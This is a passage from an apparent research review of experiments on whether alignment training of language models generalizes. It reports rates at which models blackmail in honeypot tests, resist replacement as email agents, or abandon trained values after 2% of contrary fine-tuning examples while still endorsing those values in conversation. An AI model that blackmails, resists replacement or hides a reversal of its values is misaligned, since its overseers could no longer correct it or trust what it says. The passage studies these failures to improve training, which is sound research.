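The "difficult advice" dataset achieved the same with 3 million tokens, even though the user faces the dilemma in those conversations and the model only gives advice. Kutasov and colleagues also tried leaving out the last step of the process, in which Claude rewrites each response to fit the constitution. The misbehaviour rate was then 19%. They say the step reduces misbehaviour by a factor of 19, which implies about 1% for the full process. Put together, the results look like this:

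| Situation in the training data | Before improving the responses | After improving them |
|---|---|---|
| The model faces a temptation like the one in the test | 15% | 3% (about 1% with more data) |
| A user asks for advice about a dilemma | 19% | About 1% |

Improving the responses reduced misbehaviour by at least 12 points in each row. With unimproved responses, replacing advice conversations with situations close to the test reduced it by only 4 points. In these experiments, the content of the responses mattered much more than how closely the situations matched the test.

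The comparison is imperfect because the datasets differ in size and Kutasov and colleagues improved the two kinds of response by different methods. Rewriting can change the advice as well as the explanation, so a stricter test would keep every recommendation and delete only the reasons. The unimproved advice came from a model that already had instructions to follow the constitution, so just showing the principle to the model that writes the data was not enough.

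Claude Sonnet 4 had already been through Anthropic's safety training, so the advice conversations may have helped it apply existing principles to a new kind of situation. That would take much less data than teaching the principles from scratch. The result is still useful to a developer, but it supports the third premise more than the second.

Outside the honeypots, training on the near-copies did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate automated audit, while the model trained on advice did best on the audit's overall measure of misbehaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on honeypots, almost never blackmails in the test but misbehaves far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those honeypots. Those two models differ in many ways, so the audit, which compared otherwise similar models, is better evidence.

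### Unfamiliar tasks and rules without examples

The third premise is about how far an adopted principle reaches. For their main experiment, Li and colleagues wrote a spec about self-preservation. It explains how fear of being shut down can distort judgement and why a good end may not justify harmful means, and it draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. They trained the two Qwen models on 41 million tokens of documents about this spec, then on conversations of one message and one answer each. In the test, which was much less like a chat, the model had to work through a company's email, discover for itself that someone planned to replace it, and accept this.

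| Training | Misbehaviour, Qwen2.5 | Misbehaviour, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Before value training | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations that include the model's written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then the same kind of conversations | 5% | 7% |

Neither the documents nor the conversations alone came close to this. Unlike the result of the cheese experiment, this one held up well when Baines and colleagues checked it. In their tests, the released models misbehaved 3% and 11% of the time, and models they trained themselves misbehaved 6% and 11%.

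Documents may mainly reduce the number of conversations needed to produce good behaviour, rather than achieve something conversations can't. Li and colleagues varied the number of conversations from 1,250 to 80,000, and with the documents, models needed between 10 and 60 times fewer to reach the same level. But with enough conversations that included written reasoning, Qwen3 scored close to zero without any documents. Zero is the best possible score, so this test can't show whether the documents would still have helped in harder situations.

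Kutasov and colleagues found a similar effect with fictional stories and documents about the constitution, which together cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. None of the stories were specifically about blackmail, and many just showed an AI coping well with a difficult conversation. Adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The stories describe a character's motives and feelings, which ordinary example responses can't easily do. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether these descriptions matter, or whether any stories about kind and ethical AIs would work.

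Google DeepMind trained a model on conversations much like Anthropic's advice data, each with a single user message, and tested it in four situations the conversations didn't contain: a client with escalating delusions, pressure to break rules while using tools, threats to the model's autonomy, and an auditor who adapts over five turns. The conversations helped in all four tests, with effects ranging from mild to significant. Training on documents helped in most of them, often adding to the benefit of the conversations. However, the researchers spent weeks getting no benefit from documents and often badly damaged the model's abilities. They think adding the documents before the model had learned to chat helped, because this training then couldn't erase its conversational skills.

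The charter experiments are less encouraging. Seven clauses can decide which crew gets a voyage, and Baines and colleagues described all seven in the documents. In the later fine-tuning, they included only examples that a model could get right by following five of them. They then tested the model on voyages that depended on the other two:

| Model | Without charter documents | With charter documents |
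|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air | 19% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 26% | 37% |

On the two clauses, the documents closed about 42% of the gap to perfect performance in the first model and 15% in the second. Both models followed the other five clauses almost perfectly, with or without the documents. Some documents contained worked cases of clerks applying the two clauses. When Baines and colleagues replaced those cases with the same amount of general description, the gains shrank in both models. This is a serious problem for the argument from principles, because developers need principles most in situations that nobody can demonstrate.

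Their second set of experiments suggests that examples of some rules can even make models less likely to follow others. They invented a programming language called Python 4 and described eight unusual rules in documents. They then gave the models example programs that used only four of the rules, such as ending each line with two semicolons. As the models learned those four, they used the other four less often, such as writing AND and OR in capitals. In a version with reinforcement learning and written reasoning, use of the four undemonstrated rules rose but levelled off at about 20%, while use of the demonstrated ones passed 70%.

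These rules are conventions, and nobody could derive a rule about capital letters from one about semicolons. So the result doesn't show that a model would stop being honest after training on examples of kindness. But a developer who describes a whole constitution in documents and demonstrates only half of it should test whether the model follows the other half, both before and after fine-tuning.

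OpenAI found that the effect of training documents weakened as the tests became less like them. Its researchers compared a copy of the model trained on stories about well-behaved AIs, a copy trained on stories about badly behaved AIs, and a copy trained on neither. On multiple-choice questions about AIs tempted to misbehave, the first copy did best and the second did worst. The differences were largest on the questions used as a starting point for the documents. In realistic chats, both copies trained on stories did at least as well as the one trained without them. On tests where the model acted as an agent, average scores did not differ significantly.

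The stories depicting bad conduct did no harm in chat, which is odd if models learn by imitating characters. OpenAI raises the possibility that documents depicting either good or bad conduct make alignment more prominent to the model. If so, the documents' subject mattered more than the conduct they depicted.

### What later training can undo

The fourth premise has the least support. Baines and colleagues trained one copy of GLM-4.5-Air on documents about clerks who follow the charter and another on documents about clerks who choose the cheapest crew. They then trained both copies on the same 8,192 examples, in which both policies always led to the same crew. In later cases where the policies led to different crews, the first copy followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

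Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite policy and repeated the training. Charter-following in the first copy fell to 13%, and profit-seeking in the second fell to 46%. In conversation, both versions of the charter-trained model discussed the charter and endorsed it at about the same rate, so a developer who checked only what the model said about its values would have missed the reversal.

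This is less surprising than the 2% figure makes it sound. Both policies led to the same answer in the other 98% of examples, so those examples gave the model no information about which policy to prefer. Suppose a learner starts out believing, at odds of a million to one, that it should follow the charter rather than seek profit. It then sees examples of a clerk choosing the cheaper crew where the charter requires another, a choice that a charter-follower would make 5% of the time and a profit-seeker 95%. Each example shifts the odds towards profit by a factor of 95/5 = 19. Five examples shift them by 19⁵, or about 2.5 million, so the learner now favours profit. Language models don't update their beliefs by this formula, but 164 consistent examples with no counterexamples are strong evidence.

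Documents should therefore give more protection when the rest of the examples support the intended value. Baines and colleagues' repeat of the blackmail experiment is consistent with this. When they replaced 2% of the good example responses with bad ones, misbehaviour in Qwen2.5 rose from 6% to 31% if the model was trained with the documents, and from 44% to 65% if it was trained without them. The model trained with documents still behaved much better, but it lost about two fifths of the improvement from value training, and with 20% bad examples it misbehaved as often as it had before that training. Qwen3 was more robust and returned to its original rate only when 80% of the examples were bad.

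The benefit of the charter documents also depends on how the model is trained later. It fell from 34% to 8% when Baines and colleagues taught the ambiguous voyage task to another model by reinforcement learning instead of supervised fine-tuning. The charter-trained version that reasoned in writing often used ideas from the charter to narrow down the crews, sometimes quoting it, but then picked the cheapest one.

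Kutasov and colleagues trained four versions of a small Claude model with reinforcement learning in environments meant to make it harmless. Here, by contrast, the benefits of constitution documents and good conversations lasted throughout the training, and behaviour kept improving. But the training rewarded the same kind of conduct that the documents encouraged. The charter experiment rewarded answers that fitted both policies, whereas OpenAI's later training covered subjects such as mathematics and coding and included no safety training. So Kutasov and colleagues show that good habits can survive more training in the same direction, which is a weaker claim than the fourth premise.

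### Why the results differ

The distance between the training data and the test explains part of the disagreement. A test can be distant because it looks different, with new tools, a longer task or another speaker, or because the right behavior depends on a different reason.

| Test | How it looked compared with the examples | Had the model learned the deciding reason? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
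| Li and colleagues: email agent facing replacement | Very different | Yes, from documents and conversations | Misbehaviour fell from 68% to 5% |
| Kutasov and colleagues: honeypots after advice data | Very different | Yes, from explained advice | Misbehaviour fell from 22% to about 1% |
| Baines and colleagues: two charter clauses | Nearly the same | Only from documents | Charter-following rose from 19% to 53% |
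| OpenAI: agent tests after stories | Very different | Partly, from stories alone | No significant difference |

In the first two rows, models coped with a completely new format when the reason for the right choice was familiar from the examples. In the third, the format was familiar, but models struggled when the deciding clause had never made a difference in the examples. A new reason may therefore be a bigger obstacle than a new format, though the comparison can't prove this because the rows involve different models and different kinds of value.

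This also makes OpenAI's result seem less like a contradiction. Its stories included reasons for the characters' choices, and its 340 million tokens were about eight times what Li and colleagues used, but it did no fine-tuning on examples of the intended values. Li and colleagues also found that training on documents alone worked much less well than training on both documents and examples.

The kind of document probably matters too. Li and colleagues' spec gave reasons that would make sense to someone tempted to save themselves. The charter documents mostly taught that clerks follow the charter because applying it exactly is their objective, which is closer to the bare rules in Li and colleagues' comparison. The charter experiments are therefore a good test of whether describing a rule can replace demonstrating it, but a weaker test of whether understanding a rule's purpose helps a model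 apply it to new situations.

Model size explains less. The larger model did better on the two charter clauses, but the Python 4 experiments varied size and the amount of text separately. These are the rates at which models used the four undemonstrated rules, before and after fine-tuning on 1,024 examples of the others:

| Model | Same amount of text for every model | More text for larger models |
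|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 39% → 8% | 48% → 9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 49% → 26% | 60% → 24% |
| GLM-4.5-Air (110B) | 41% → 11% | 75% → 50% |

When trained on the same documents, the largest model forgot nearly as much as the smallest. It retained more only when trained on about five times as much text. Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences mean little, but these results give no evidence that size alone helps a model retain a principle.

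Published successes may also give too favourable a picture. Kutasov and colleagues set out to describe the techniques that had worked surprisingly well. Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), at the same company, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Both accounts can be true if only the best methods generalize well. In that case, a developer planning a new dataset should expect it to generalize poorly until a test shows otherwise.

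Training against a specific failure can sometimes generalize further than Anthropic's honeypot training did. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods for ten problems, including deception and flattery, and measure their progress on public benchmarks. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in long simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. The agents worked on one failure at a time and tried to improve several benchmarks at once, which probably discouraged methods that worked on only one style of question. The results show that training against deception in some situations can reduce it in others, but they don't show that it makes a model better at, say,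 accepting replacement.

### Reasons as something to cover

If a new reason is a bigger obstacle than a new setting, developers who teach principles still need coverage, but they have to cover reasons more carefully than settings. Li and colleagues succeeded with a spec about fear of being shut down, and they tested the model by threatening it with replacement. A spec of the same length about tact and confidentiality might have helped much less, because it would have left out the considerations that decided the result.

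Training data may work better when it draws on a broader range of reasons. Some of Kutasov and colleagues' instructions for generating honeypot responses named one principle each, such as honesty, transparency or deference to humans, while another combined the principles. The combined instruction produced the best training data, but it was also longer and more detailed, so this evidence is only suggestive.

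A developer can treat the reason that decides what the assistant should do as another facet of the data. In the letting-agency scenario, the agency wants the assistant to deny every fault. Safety decides what the assistant should do about carbon monoxide, while honesty decides what it should say about a dripping tap. If every training conversation involved a dangerous fault, the data could vary the city, the tenant, the tools and the pressure without ever teaching the model to be honest when nobody is in danger. Labelling each conversation by its deciding reason would reveal this gap.

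A list of principles and pressures can be much shorter than a list of situations. Twenty principles, each tested against twelve kinds of pressure, make 240 combinations, so 10,000 conversations would provide about 42 for each. Ten ordinary facets of a situation, with four options each, make over a million combinations. The shorter list is enough only if conduct carries over when the ordinary facets change, and the developer would still have to vary those facets enough to avoid teaching the model a template.

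However well the data explains the reasons behind a principle, a model may still fail to notice when the principle applies. A nurse may understand confidentiality perfectly and still discuss a patient in a crowded lift because it doesn't occur to her that anyone is listening. Similarly, a model might be committed to honesty without noticing that leaving a failed test out of a report is misleading. Noticing is a separate skill from understanding, and it probably takes practice on varied situations, including ones where nobody points out the problem.

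A single experiment could measure how much each kind of coverage contributes. The developer would leave one reason out of the examples and, separately, one setting, such as working through email. The trained model would then face four sets of new scenarios:

| | Familiar setting | New setting |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar reason** | Baseline | Shows whether conduct carries over to new settings |
| **New reason** | Shows whether the model can extend its principles | Shows whether the two difficulties add up |

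The developer should repeat this with several reasons and settings, since some will matter more than others. It should also train one version with documents that explain the missing reason and one without them. If misbehaviour rises mainly in the bottom row, the next batch of data should add reasons. If it rises mainly in the right-hand column, the model needs examples in more settings, even if the explanations are already good.
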